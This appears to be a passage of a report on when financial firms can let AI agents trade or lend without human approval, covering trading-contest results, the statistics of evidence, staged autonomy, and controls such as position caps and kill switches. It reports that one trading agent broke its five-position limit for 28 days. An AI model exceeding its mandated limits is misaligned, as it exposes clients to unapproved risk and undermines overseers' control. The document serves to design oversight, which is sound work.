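After an assumed fee of 0.09%, the four agents' average results ranged from a gain of 0.836% per trade to a loss of 0.043%. The average over all trades was a gain of 0.050%, so a true trading cost of 0.14% would have erased the profit. The difference between the best and worst agents was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for trades on the same day being related. The best agent also broke the five-position limit for 28 days, so its record does not show what it would have earned by following all its rules.

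Another agent made a small profit, but the trades that closed under its own exit rules broke almost exactly even overall. All of the profit came from 26 other trades, most of which closed during an outage in August, when the stops and targets were switched off.

None of this shows what share of the profit came from the rules, because Naja and colleagues did not run the same agents without them. They also did not run the rules with random trades in place of the model's choices. Either comparison would have helped a buyer decide whether the model was worth paying for.

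| Test | Length | Scale | Result | Passive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in *Profit Mirage*, after the training cutoff | 6 months, simulated | 5 agents, one later period | Returns 50–72% lower than in the earlier period | Nasdaq-100 up 13.4% |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | Just over 2 weeks, real money | 6 models, one run each | 2 in profit; about 30% lost in total | Bitcoin roughly unchanged |
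| Alpha Arena, US shares | 2 weeks | 8 models, four contests | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third lost in total | None reported |
| Hygentra's agents | 6.5 months, mostly simulated | 4 agents, 24 runs | Average gain of 0.050% per trade | Bitcoin up 4.3% |

The last row does not allow a fair comparison with an index. An average gain per trade is not a return on savings, and Hygentra's data omit the size of most positions, so nobody can calculate what an account would have earned. Naja and colleagues also cite *StockBench*, a four-month test on large US companies in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding the shares. All these records are far too short to show lasting skill. They give an investor no good reason to replace an index fund with a language-model agent, but a firm would learn little from them about the value of a human veto.

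### When a manager should override a trade

Many quantitative managers believe that overrides destroy value. One reason is that people tend to intervene when they are frightened, which is often after prices have fallen. Another is that a strategy with overrides differs from the one the firm tested, so its historical results become a poor guide. Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, said publicly that his firm did not override its computer.

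Other managers keep a veto for events outside the model's data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A fund might face a similar case when a price feed fails or a government suddenly bans trading in a country's shares.

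Both sides can accept Meehl's broken-leg example, but they disagree about how often managers wrongly think they have found such an exception. Suppose a model's trades gain 1% with probability 55% and lose 1% otherwise, for an average gain of 0.10%. A manager who vetoes trades without any special knowledge gives up an average of 0.10% per veto. One veto that avoids a 30% loss would offset 300 of these on positions of the same size.

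Suppose such a rescue happens once every ten years. A manager who vetoes 250 trades a year makes 2,500 vetoes in that time and gives up about 250% of one position to save 30%. If she vetoes only five a year, she gives up about 5% for the same rescue. The veto is worth keeping if she uses it rarely and still recognises the important case.

There is some evidence that investors intervene too often. *Adding Your Two Cents May Cost a Lot Over the Long Term* (2012), by the fund manager Joel Greenblatt, compares two types of account at his firm, which picks shares by formula. Clients could let the firm follow the formula or choose shares from its list themselves. Over two years, the automatic accounts gained 84.1% and the self-managed accounts 59.4%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 62.7%. The comparison may be biased, because clients chose their own type of account and Greenblatt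 had a product to sell. The clients were amateurs, so professional overrides might have done better.

The evidence on professional funds is less direct. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the performance from 1996 to 2014 of hedge funds that follow systematic rules and hedge funds whose managers use discretion. The two groups performed similarly after adjustment for risk. Some of the researchers worked for Man Group, which runs systematic funds. The result gives investors little reason to avoid rule-based funds, but the study did not measure the effect of human overrides within individual funds.

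Funds run mainly by machine learning do not yet show whether human intervention helps, because a fund's overall return does not isolate the effect of that intervention. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, opened a fund in 2024 with about $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning developed by the firm's AIA Labs. The AI Powered Equity ETF has used AI to choose US shares since 2017, and it trailed the S&P 500 over its first seven years.

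Even Simons sometimes overrode the computer. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) describes how Simons had his firm cut its positions in August 2007, when many quantitative funds were losing money at once. Prices recovered within days, so the cuts probably reduced the fund's profit that year. But Simons could not have known that prices would recover, and a fund that has borrowed heavily may fail before they do. Reducing the fund's total risk also required much less insight into individual shares than choosing which trades looked wrong would have.

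Managers can also correct a model's biases. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, says that models have personalities that a manager has to handle almost like a human analyst's, and that telling a model about its bias can improve its results. In Alpha Arena, for example, Claude mostly bet on rising prices and Qwen readily borrowed large amounts. A manager who corrects such a tendency once affects every later trade without approving any of them.

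A fund can measure the effect of its overrides more easily than a lender can. When a loan officer refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid, but a share's price keeps moving after a manager vetoes the purchase. The fund can record each veto with its reason and later calculate what the trade would have earned. This works best for small trades in heavily traded shares, where the fund's order would hardly have changed the price. The record should also include approved trades, because the manager may have let through some that she should have vetoed.

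## How much evidence would justify removing human approval

A fund that records its vetoes will eventually have to decide whether the AI can trade without human approval. A lender whose officers have approved a model's proposals for two years with few complaints faces the same decision. A good record alone is not enough to justify removing approval, because a weak system can also go two years without an obvious failure.

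The evidence is sufficient to remove human approval if the data would probably have looked different had the AI alone been worse than the AI with a human by an amount that matters. No amount of data can rule out a tiny difference. Suppose a lender lets a model decide alone on 5,000 loans, compares them with 5,000 that officers approved, and finds similar default rates. If the true rates were 3.3% for the model and 3.0% with the officers, a standard test on samples of this size would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the difference. The lender would probably have seen the same result either way, so it is very weak evidence that the officers can be removed without increasing defaults.

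The four calculations below estimate how much evidence different decisions need. They are illustrations, and no regulator has set these numbers as standards.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system has made *n* decisions without a serious failure, such as an order for a thousand times the intended number of shares. If each decision has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a firm needs about 300,000 decisions without a serious failure. At 1,000 decisions a day, that takes about 300 working days.

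Even a good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 300,000, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of making 300,000 decisions without a failure. After a single failure, the firm would need about 474,000 decisions in total to reach the same bound.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If a firm's checks catch only 40% of serious failures, its bound rises from 3/*n* to 7.5/*n*, and it needs 750,000 clean decisions instead of 300,000 to support the same bound. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes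 for drug trials. If only 3,000 of a lender's 300,000 clean decisions concerned self-employed applicants, the bound for them is one in 1,000.

How low the bound needs to be depends on what a review is worth. Leaving aside mistaken overrides, review costs more than it saves when *p*·*d*·*L* is less than *c*, where, as before, *d* is the reviewer's chance of catching a failure, *L* the loss avoided and *c* the cost of the review. With 3/*n* in place of *p*, the firm needs

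*n* > 3*dL*/*c*.

If a failure costs $1 million, a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches every failure, *n*, the number of clean decisions needed, is 300,000. If the reviewer catches only 40% of failures, *n* is 120,000. If the catch rate stays at 40% but a failure costs $10,000, *n* is 1,200. A firm therefore needs less evidence to remove a poor reviewer than a good one, and much less when each failure costs little.

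A firm may also have relevant information that isn't in the record. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining all available information with the data, and warn that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. For example, if tests of a nearly identical system deserve as much weight as 200,000 clean decisions, the firm needs only 100,000 more. Choosing that weight is difficult, especially when the company selling the system supplies the tests.

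Driverless cars raise the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that developers would have to drive the cars millions and perhaps billions of miles to show that they reliably avoid injuries and deaths. It concluded that developers would need other ways to test them. Firms whose failures are rare and very expensive are in a similar position.

### Loan defaults

For common failures such as loan defaults, a lender can compare two rates directly. Suppose it wants to tell a default rate of 3.0% from one of 3.3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of loans needed in each group is roughly

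(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.030 × 0.970 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.003²,

or about 53,000. A lender that makes 5,000 loans a year would need 21 years to fill both groups.

The difference is small but worth detecting. If each default costs $5,000, an extra 0.3 percentage points costs $15 per loan, more than a $10 review. Detecting a larger difference takes far less data. About 14,000 loans in each group would be enough to distinguish a 3.0% default rate from 3.6%. A small lender can therefore rule out a large increase in defaults fairly quickly, but to detect smaller increases it will have to rely on evidence from other lenders, whose applicants may differ from its own.

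### Investment returns

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio *S*, the average yearly return above that of cash divided by the volatility of that return. After *T* years, the average return is *S*√*T* standard errors above zero. To show that *S* is above zero at the usual 5% level, an investor therefore needs about

*T* = (1.96/*S*)² years,

which is 3.8 years for a ratio of 1 and 15.4 years for a ratio of 0.5. Measuring returns daily does not shorten the wait, because each daily return carries proportionally more noise.

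These figures are also optimistic. After 3.8 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only a 50% chance of passing. To reach the 80% power used in the lending example, the investor would need 7.8 years if the true ratio is 1 and 31 years if it is 0.5.

A ratio above zero shows only that the strategy makes money. To decide whether to remove a manager's veto, the fund has to compare returns with and without the vetoes. If the vetoes add 0.5% a year on average and the difference in returns has a volatility of 1%, the ratio for that difference is 0.5, and the fund again needs 15.4 years of data.

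As in the trading contests, the best of several strategies may only be the luckiest. If a firm tries 20 independent strategies that are all worthless, the best will, on average, have a measured ratio of nearly 1.9 over one year. The simplest remedy is to choose one strategy and judge it only on new data. Historical tests can't replace those data if a language model has already memorized the prices, as the agents in *Profit Mirage* apparently had.

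### Crises

For crises there is no realistic waiting time. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database by Laeven and Valencia in which a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If years were independent, the chance that a five-year record contains no crisis would be

(42/43)⁵ = 0.89.

Crisis years tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably higher. A firm would have to wait about 127 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

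One crisis would not be enough either, because each differs in its details. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the importance of subprime mortgages packaged into complex securities became obvious only after 2008. A firm's record therefore provides almost no evidence about AI wrong-way risk. The firm has to rely on stress tests and on limits that hold however the system behaves, or keep people in charge of decisions that would matter in a crisis.

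### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose a model would approve 6,000 of 10,000 applications, but loan officers refuse 500 of those. Of the 5,500 borrowers who receive loans, 165 default, a rate of 3.0%. If the model had decided alone, the other 500 applicants would also have received loans, and all of them might have repaid or all might have defaulted. The overall default rate could therefore have been anywhere from 2.75% to 11.1%.

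*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomizing whether the human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation and measuring how much the recommendation changes people's error rate. This experiment can only put bounds on how well the AI would do alone, because a person still makes every decision.

A lender that may let the AI decide alone can go further by using a lottery to choose which applications an officer reviews. Suppose the officers' group of 10,000 applications has the results above, while the AI alone makes 6,000 loans in a second group of 10,000, of which 200 default and 5,800 repay. Let *G* be the number of creditworthy applicants in each group. Every default is an error, and so is every creditworthy applicant who gets no loan. The numbers of errors are then

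AI alone: 200 + (*G* − 5,800) = *G* − 5,600

AI with officers: 165 + (*G* − 5,335) = *G* − 5,170.

Nobody knows *G*, but the lottery makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare their errors. The AI alone made 430 fewer errors. It made 35 more bad loans but lent to 465 more people who repaid.

If a default costs $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $800, using the AI alone leaves the lender $197,000 better off, not counting the officers' time. But the AI's default rate was higher, at 3.3% compared with 3.0% for the officers. A lender that compared only default rates, rather than profit per application, would have kept the officers for the wrong reason.

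Some outcomes also take too long to appear. Suppose 3% of three-year loans eventually default, but only a tenth of those defaults happen in the first six months. A lender that checks after six months would have to tell 0.30% from 0.33%, which takes about 550,000 loans in each group, instead of the 53,000 needed to tell 3.0% from 3.3%. It could use missed payments as an early warning if these have predicted defaults well in the past. But early defaults may come mostly from fraud and later ones mostly from job losses, so a model could do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

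### A changed market or a changed model

Even a long record with complete outcomes may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Good lending results from a period of falling unemployment are little evidence of how a model would perform in a recession. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that firms should not assume old evidence still applies just because it was valid when they collected it. Someone has to check that the applicants, products and market are still similar enough to those in the record.

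A model update raises the same problem more suddenly. Anderson (2026), a lawyer writing about enforcement risk in finance, warns that a system a firm evaluated six months ago may work differently after its underlying model changes, even though staff still use the same interface. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that tool updates can also change how an agent executes its decisions, even when its mandate stays the same.

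A lender that changes models can still use part of the old record. It can run past applications through the new model and see which decisions change. Suppose it replays 300,000 decisions that had no failures, and the two models agree on 99.5% of them. The known outcomes still apply to those, but the other 1,500 decisions are untested. If all 1,500 were failures, the failure rate would be one in 200, so the old bound of one in 100,000 no longer holds. People could review them for about $15,000, at $10 each, which is much cheaper than waiting for another 300,000 decisions without a failure.

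This works much less well for trading, because different orders would have moved prices and left the firm with different positions. It is also unreliable for language models that can give different answers to the same question. If the vendor updates such a model every three months, a firm making 1,000 decisions a day will never reach 300,000 decisions on one version.

### Records that include a reviewer

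When a person reviews an AI's decisions, the error rate of the final decisions depends on both the AI and the reviewer. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors. If the reviewer never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, the final decisions are wrong 1.2% of the time. Removing the reviewer would raise the error rate to 2%, so a manager who took 1.2% to be the AI's own error rate would underestimate how often the AI will be wrong without review.

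Counting corrections instead creates the opposite problem. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent more autonomy in each skill based partly on how few of its outputs needed human correction. In this example, reviewers correct 0.8% of decisions. If they become complacent and catch only 10% of errors, the correction rate falls to 0.2%, and the AI appears four times better than before.

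Software developers have the same difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions. In about 91% of the visible cases where a problem was resolved, users had to correct the agent explicitly. The study can't estimate how many failures users didn't notice, because a user who accepts a false claim that the work is finished leaves no correction to count.

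A firm should therefore save each proposal before the reviewer sees it and have someone else grade a random sample, including proposals that the reviewer approved. It should also match the evidence to the authority it plans to give the AI. Han notes that a credit agent needs more evidence when it denies loans than when it summarises files, even if the model is identical. Likewise, an agent's good investment research does not show that it can place orders safely.

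### Handing over in stages

Because no single test covers all these problems, a firm can reduce approval in stages and collect new evidence at each one. Proposals for supervising AI agents often call this graduated autonomy. The agent has to earn lighter supervision by performing reliably, and the closeness of supervision also depends on how risky and reversible its actions are. A possible sequence for loans or trades is:

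| Stage | What people do | What the firm can learn | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel running | Make every decision without seeing the AI's | Where people and the AI disagree | The AI stays here until it stops making obvious errors |
| Approval of every decision | Accept or reject each proposal | Which proposals reviewers reject, and why | A serious error with no clear cause |
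| Approval of exceptions | Decide large or unusual cases | How routine cases turn out without approval | Too many errors in routine cases |
| Random audit | Check a random sample of the AI's decisions afterwards | The error rate across all kinds of case | Errors in the sample exceed a set number |
| AI-only execution within limits | Set limits and review overall results | Long-term results | A new model, an unfamiliar market or a breached limit |

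Silent running, in which the AI's decisions are recorded but not carried out, is safe but provides limited evidence. If the AI would have approved a loan that the officer refused, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid it, and a simulated order does not affect the market price. When a person approves every decision, the AI's decisions have real effects for the first time, but the results reflect the reviewer's judgment as well as the AI's.

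At the third stage, the firm has to decide what counts as an exception. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests escalating trades with a large impact, new trading partners and unusual payments. It also suggests a review when an agent is suspiciously confident in an ambiguous situation, because someone may have manipulated it. Such a review would help with the confident mistakes that a referral rule can miss. The firm can also send some routine cases, chosen by lottery, to a reviewer, which gives it the direct comparison described above.

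The random audit stage is already a form of AI-only execution, with closer checks afterwards. An audit of 2% of loans has only a 2% chance of including any particular bad loan. But if one flaw affects 200 loans, the audit has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Even if auditors recognise the flaw in only 40% of the affected loans they check, they still have about an 80% chance of finding it. Random audits are therefore a good way to find repeated flaws in consumer lending, but they offer little protection against a single disastrous trade.

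Some decisions should probably never move to AI-only execution. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for regulated finance and reserves the highest for well-understood areas with a low risk of catastrophe.

Firms should also be wary of schedules that count only time. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors during the evaluation. If each cycle had 500 decisions, eight cycles without a critical error would rule out only a failure rate above about one in 1,300. That could be plenty of evidence for small loans but far too little for large trades.

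### Moving back

Several of these proposals make demotion faster than promotion. Under *HAIF*, a critical error demotes the AI immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion without formal approval. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting coding agents when test results or live performance cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. Faster demotion makes sense when an unnoticed flaw could cost much more than the wages for an unnecessary month of human review.

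A very sensitive rule would keep switching the AI between acting alone and needing human approval. Suppose a lender accepts an error rate of 1% and audits 500 decisions a month, so it expects five errors. If it restores human approval whenever auditors find ten or more, a system working normally will trigger the rule in about 3% of months, or about once every two and a half years. If the error rate triples, the rule has a 93% chance of triggering in the first month. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* also suggests a waiting period before the system regains its authority.

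A firm can return to human approval only if it still has people who can do the work. A lender that dismissed its underwriters after a successful handover can't restore human approval within a week, even if its policy requires it. Random audits also help, because they give a small group of underwriters regular practice on real cases.

These frameworks are proposals, and most were written for software agents in general. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* leaves experiments on its promotion and demotion rules for future work. The main argument for a staged handover is therefore that each stage exposes the firm to less risk than an immediate switch would.

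### The comparison with human staff

One might object that we don't require this much evidence before trusting people. A bank does not wait for 53,000 loans before it trusts a new loan officer, and most fund managers could not prove their skill after 15 years. Learner drivers don't have to complete the millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for driverless cars. Few traders have managed money through more than one or two crises.

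The objection is partly right. If a firm demands proof that the AI is safe alone but assumes that its reviewers help, it may pay for years of useless or harmful review. The bankers in the German investment experiment, for example, probably did not improve the AI's advice by much. Reviewers should pass the same comparison as the AI, and when neither the AI alone nor the AI with human approval has clearly done better, the firm should consider which mistake would cost less. For small loans, removing approval on modest evidence and watching the results may well be reasonable.

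For larger risks, there are good reasons to require more of an AI than of a human loan officer. An officer who misreads a certain kind of pay slip affects perhaps 40 applications a day, while a model repeats the mistake on every such application the lender receives. Employers also know a good deal about how people fail, from long experience of working with them, so they have more of what Winkler and colleagues call prior information about a new officer than about a new model.

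Banks also give human staff authority in stages. A new loan officer typically starts with a low approval limit and sends larger loans to a senior colleague, and the bank raises the limit as the officer gains experience. Traders have position limits that work in a similar way. A staged handover applies this practice to AI, except that the bank has to check the AI again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

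## Which decisions suit AI-only execution, and the controls that replace approval

Which decisions a lender can leave to an AI system depends on how much the system's mistakes cost as well as how often it makes them. Banks raise a new loan officer's approval limit slowly for the same reason: mistakes on large loans cost more, even if the officer makes them no more often. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time both when it raises credit-card limits by $500 and when it approves corporate loans of $20 million. If a mistake costs the lender $300 on a card and $8 million on a corporate loan, the expected loss is $3 per limit increase and $80,000 per corporate loan.

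The lender can also undo a mistaken limit increase. If the cardholder has spent only $100 of the extra $500 when the lender notices the mistake, it can withdraw the other $400. A lender usually can't recall a corporate loan while the borrower keeps to the terms. Under AI-only execution, a later review is much less useful if it comes too late to reverse anything. Many decisions are only partly reversible. A lender can reopen a mortgage application it wrongly refused, but by then someone else may have bought the house.

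An error rate is also meaningful only if people agree on what counts as an error. If a portfolio should hold 60% shares, anyone can check how close it is. But a bank may accept a small profit on a corporate loan to win the company's other business, and two of the bank's executives may disagree about whether that was a mistake even after the company has repaid. An AI that is "99% accurate" on such loans may only have matched one executive's opinion 99% of the time.

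### Six criteria for using AI

Danielsson, in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, lists six questions, which he developed with Uthemann, for judging whether AI suits a task:

1. Does the AI have enough data?
2. Are the rules fixed?
3. Can people give the AI clear objectives?
4. Does the institution make the decision on its own?
5. Can people attribute responsibility for misbehaviour and mistakes?
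6. Would mistakes be catastrophic?

A suitable task gets a "yes" to the first five and a "no" to the last.

The economists Danielsson and Uthemann wrote these questions for financial authorities, such as central banks. They expect AI to help with day-to-day supervision, where data are ample, the rules mostly stay the same while a decision is made, and mistakes do little harm. Crisis management is unsuited to AI on nearly every question. Governments, courts and private firms work out what they want as the crisis unfolds, and governments may even change the law. Danielsson notes that Switzerland did so when it dealt with the failing bank Credit Suisse.

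A firm usually has plenty of data on its own routine decisions, but even a billion share prices from ordinary trading reveal little about a crash. It should therefore apply the questions specifically to its data on the outcomes that could ruin it.

No market has permanently fixed rules, but a firm can use the looser standard that Danielsson and Uthemann apply to routine supervision. A trading system needs the rules to hold for seconds, while a lender needs the link between an applicant's bank records and repayment to hold for years. That link may weaken once applicants learn what the model rewards. This is a version of Goodhart's law, quoted by Danielsson and Uthemann, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when an authority starts using it for control.

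Firms generally have clearer objectives than authorities, since most want profit within some limit on risk. But an AI system with several aims may still rank them badly, for example by putting profit above the spirit of the law. The fourth question concerns politicians and courts for an authority, while for a firm it concerns the other parties to a deal, such as banks that share a loan.

Authorities worry that managers will blame the AI for mistakes. Within the firm, a named person should be responsible for the mandate and limits, though this does not settle who is legally liable. The firm's records should show whether the data, the model or the mandate caused a mistake.

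Finally, whether a loss is catastrophic depends on the firm's capital. A $5 million loss is trivial for a large bank but could close a small broker. A firm can also change its answer to this question more easily than its answers to the others, because capping the size of a position limits the loss on it.

The list doesn't cover whether the institution can reverse a decision, or whether someone outside the institution bears the loss. A firm should add both questions, particularly in lending.

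### Five decisions compared

The table applies the six criteria to five decisions. The answers are judgments, and another firm might reasonably judge some of them differently. The fourth column covers a market-maker, which continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share and earns the small gap between its two prices.

| | Small credit-limit increase | Mortgage refusal | Routine portfolio rebalancing | Market-making in a liquid share | Large corporate loan |
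|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data? | Yes | Partly; refused applicants leave no repayment record | Yes | Yes for normal days, no for crashes | No |
| Fixed rules? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | For seconds at a time | No; the parties negotiate terms |
| Clear objective? | Yes | Partly; profit and fairness may conflict | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Firm decides alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
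| Clear responsibility? | Yes | Yes, if the lender records its reasons | Yes | Yes, with full records | Partly; several teams or banks take part |
| Bearable mistakes? | Yes | Yes for the lender, perhaps not for the applicant | Yes | Only with strict limits | No |
| AI-only execution? | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable with automatic limits | Unsuitable |

If a single decision could close the firm, that risk outweighs any amount of data, so counting the favourable answers would be a mistake. Market-making and corporate lending both risk large losses, but a market-maker can cap its position at any size, whereas a $50 million loan puts $50 million at risk from the start.

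The cap matters in market-making because one price move can erase the profit from many trades. A firm that buys 500 shares at $100.00 and sells them at $100.02 makes $10. If it is holding 10,000 shares when the price falls by 1%, it loses $10,000, which is the profit on 1,000 such trades. People can't realistically approve each price because the firm may change its prices many times a second. The firm must choose between AI, an older rule-based program and staying out of the market.

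A mortgage refusal is unsuitable for AI-only execution mainly because of the harm to the applicant. Mortgages are also large enough to pay for a conversation that could reveal missing information, while a $2,000 car-repair loan was not always large enough. The lender could still let the AI approve straightforward applications and send proposed refusals to an underwriter.

Routine rebalancing is well suited to AI-only execution, partly because a fixed rule could do much of it and the AI decides only when and how to trade. The same sale on the worst market day of a decade would be assessed differently, so the controls have to detect when a trade is no longer routine, even if the agent doesn't.

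### The controls on one order

Suppose an AI agent rebalances a $200 million pension portfolio and decides to buy 20,000 shares at about $50 each, an order worth about $1 million. No person will approve the order, so the fund's controls have to check it before it reaches the exchange.

A program first checks the agent's authority. The agent has its own login that works only for this account. It can buy shares on an approved list but can't trade options, borrow money or transfer cash out. Giving a system only the access it needs is called least privilege. JPMorgan Chase lists it among its controls on agents in a reply to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. Software that the agent can't alter should enforce the limits. The agent may not follow a written instruction, and one of Hygentra's trading agents broke its position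 limit.

The next checks limit each order's size and price. The fund might reject any order that is above 50,000 shares or $2.5 million, or priced more than 2% away from the last trade. These checks immediately catch an order for 20 million shares, and they can also catch bad data. If a faulty feed shows a $50 share at $5, an agent buying $1 million worth will order 200,000 shares, which would cost $10 million. The share limit blocks the order, but a dollar limit that uses the same faulty feed would let it through. The controls therefore need their own source of prices.

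An agent can still do a lot of damage with orders that are each acceptable. One hundred orders of $1 million would pass every size check and spend $100 million. A $5 million cap on any one company's shares stops the agent after five such orders for the same company, but only if the cap counts orders the exchange has not yet filled. Otherwise the agent could send ten before the first is filled.

The fund may add a cap on losses, such as a halt to new purchases once the agent's trades have lost $100,000 that day. But if the agent holds $5 million of a share that opens 10% lower, the fund has lost $500,000 before the halt takes effect, so it needs the position cap to limit sudden losses.

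Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour that breaks no limit, such as a burst of cancelled orders. The consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also recommends watching which tools and data an agent uses, since an agent that searches customer records it doesn't need may have strayed from its task.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a firm's agents send 10,000 orders a day, one of which is faulty, and a detector flags 90% of faulty orders and 1% of good ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the same problem for authorities that try to monitor the whole financial system. False alarms do less harm if the response to each one is mild. For example, the software could hold a flagged order for a few seconds while it checks the data again,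 and call a person only if several alarms arrive together.

If something is clearly wrong, a person or a program uses the kill switch. Suppose the agent has ordered 20,000 shares for the fund and the exchange has filled 8,000. The switch blocks the agent's login and cancels the order for the other 12,000, but the fund still owns the first 8,000, which are worth $400,000 and which it may not want. If the agent was selling bonds to pay for the shares, the fund may also be short of cash.

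Someone therefore has to take over, and that person needs access to the account, the authority to trade, and a list of positions from the broker, because the agent's records may be wrong. They can finish the purchase with an ordinary execution algorithm, sell the 8,000 shares or wait. The FSB draft describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual move from autonomous to human operation.

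### The controls on lending

Loans need similar controls, but their errors accumulate over weeks rather than seconds. A lender that normally makes 500 loans a day might cap the number at 600. The cap stops a model that suddenly approves everyone, but it does little against a fraud ring whose forged pay slips produce a few extra approvals a day, since the total stays below 600.

A narrower cap limits the loss further. If the lender allows at most five loans a day to people who claim the same employer, and discovers the fraud when the first payments fall due after 30 days, the ring can take no more than 5 loans × 30 days × $10,000 = $1.5 million through that employer. The ring can invent more employers, so the lender should set similar caps for shared addresses, devices and bank accounts.

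Approval-rate alarms give a much earlier warning than defaults. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and usually approves 60%. If applications are independent, the standard error of the daily rate is about 1.5 percentage points. An alarm that sounds when the rate is more than three standard errors from 60% will go off by chance about once a year. If a model update raises the true rate to 66%, the alarm has about an 80% chance of sounding on the first day.

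The alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be for the better, such as when a new advertising campaign attracts stronger applicants. It can also miss changes that cancel out between groups of applicants. If 50 of the applicants are self-employed, the daily standard error for that group is about 7 points, so the lender will need to combine a week or more of applications to notice a modest change.

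The lender can also refer unusual files to an underwriter, for example when an income is higher than any in the model's training data or two documents contain conflicting information. These rules use facts about the file, so they can catch some cases where the model gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score. A low confidence score can be another reason to refer a file.

Stopping the AI is less disruptive in lending, where applications can wait, but the lender still needs enough people to work through them. Ten underwriters who spend 15 minutes on each file can handle 320 applications in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 applications arrive each day, the backlog grows by 680 a day and passes 2,000 on the third day. The lender could keep an older scoring model ready for small loans and have the underwriters review the rest.

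These controls do little for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. For such cases, the FSB draft lists "contestability", which gives customers a way to appeal to a person. An appeal process costs the lender nothing when nobody uses it, but it only helps applicants who suspect a mistake.

### When an agent has to ask

Even an agent that normally acts alone will face some decisions it should not make. The FSB published its final practices on October 15, 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the level of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Firms define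 the triggers themselves, and the FSB's guidance is not binding.

In the June draft's examples, a firm could require human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. It could also require approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. It could deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment.

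A firm can estimate a sensible value for the first trigger from the cost of review. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's orders are wrong, a reviewer catches 40% of those, a wrong order costs 10% of its value, and a review costs $50 including the delay. Leaving aside mistaken overrides, approval pays for itself when an order is larger than

$50 / (0.001 × 0.40 × 0.10) = $1.25 million.

The $1 million share purchase would go through without approval. If the reviewer caught only 10% of errors, the threshold would rise to $5 million.

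The review threshold should apply to the whole purchase, not to each order. Agents and execution algorithms routinely split large trades, so an agent could buy $5 million of shares in five orders without reaching the threshold, even if it isn't trying to avoid review.

"High-risk" is a harder trigger to apply, because someone or something has to decide which actions qualify. If the agent decides, it may misjudge the risk because it has misunderstood its task. The final practices warn that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A safer trigger is a list of facts that separate software can check, such as a new trading partner, an unlisted asset or an increase in borrowing. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities may change when it receives new tools or prompts. New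 tools or prompts should therefore also trigger approval, at least until the firm has tested the altered agent.

The FSB dropped the draft's suggestion of adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version says that agents "do not reason like humans". The change matters for limits that firms wrote for people. A trader with a $5 million limit is unlikely to buy the same wrong share in every account she manages, so her firm may never have needed a rule against it. An agent with the same limit in each of 50 accounts could buy $250 million worth without breaching its controls.

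### Automatic limits and human intervention

*Illusion of Control* favors automated limits over human review, drawing on the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash in US markets. It proposes automatic halts that adapt to conditions, constraints on models before firms approve them, and AI agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to people.

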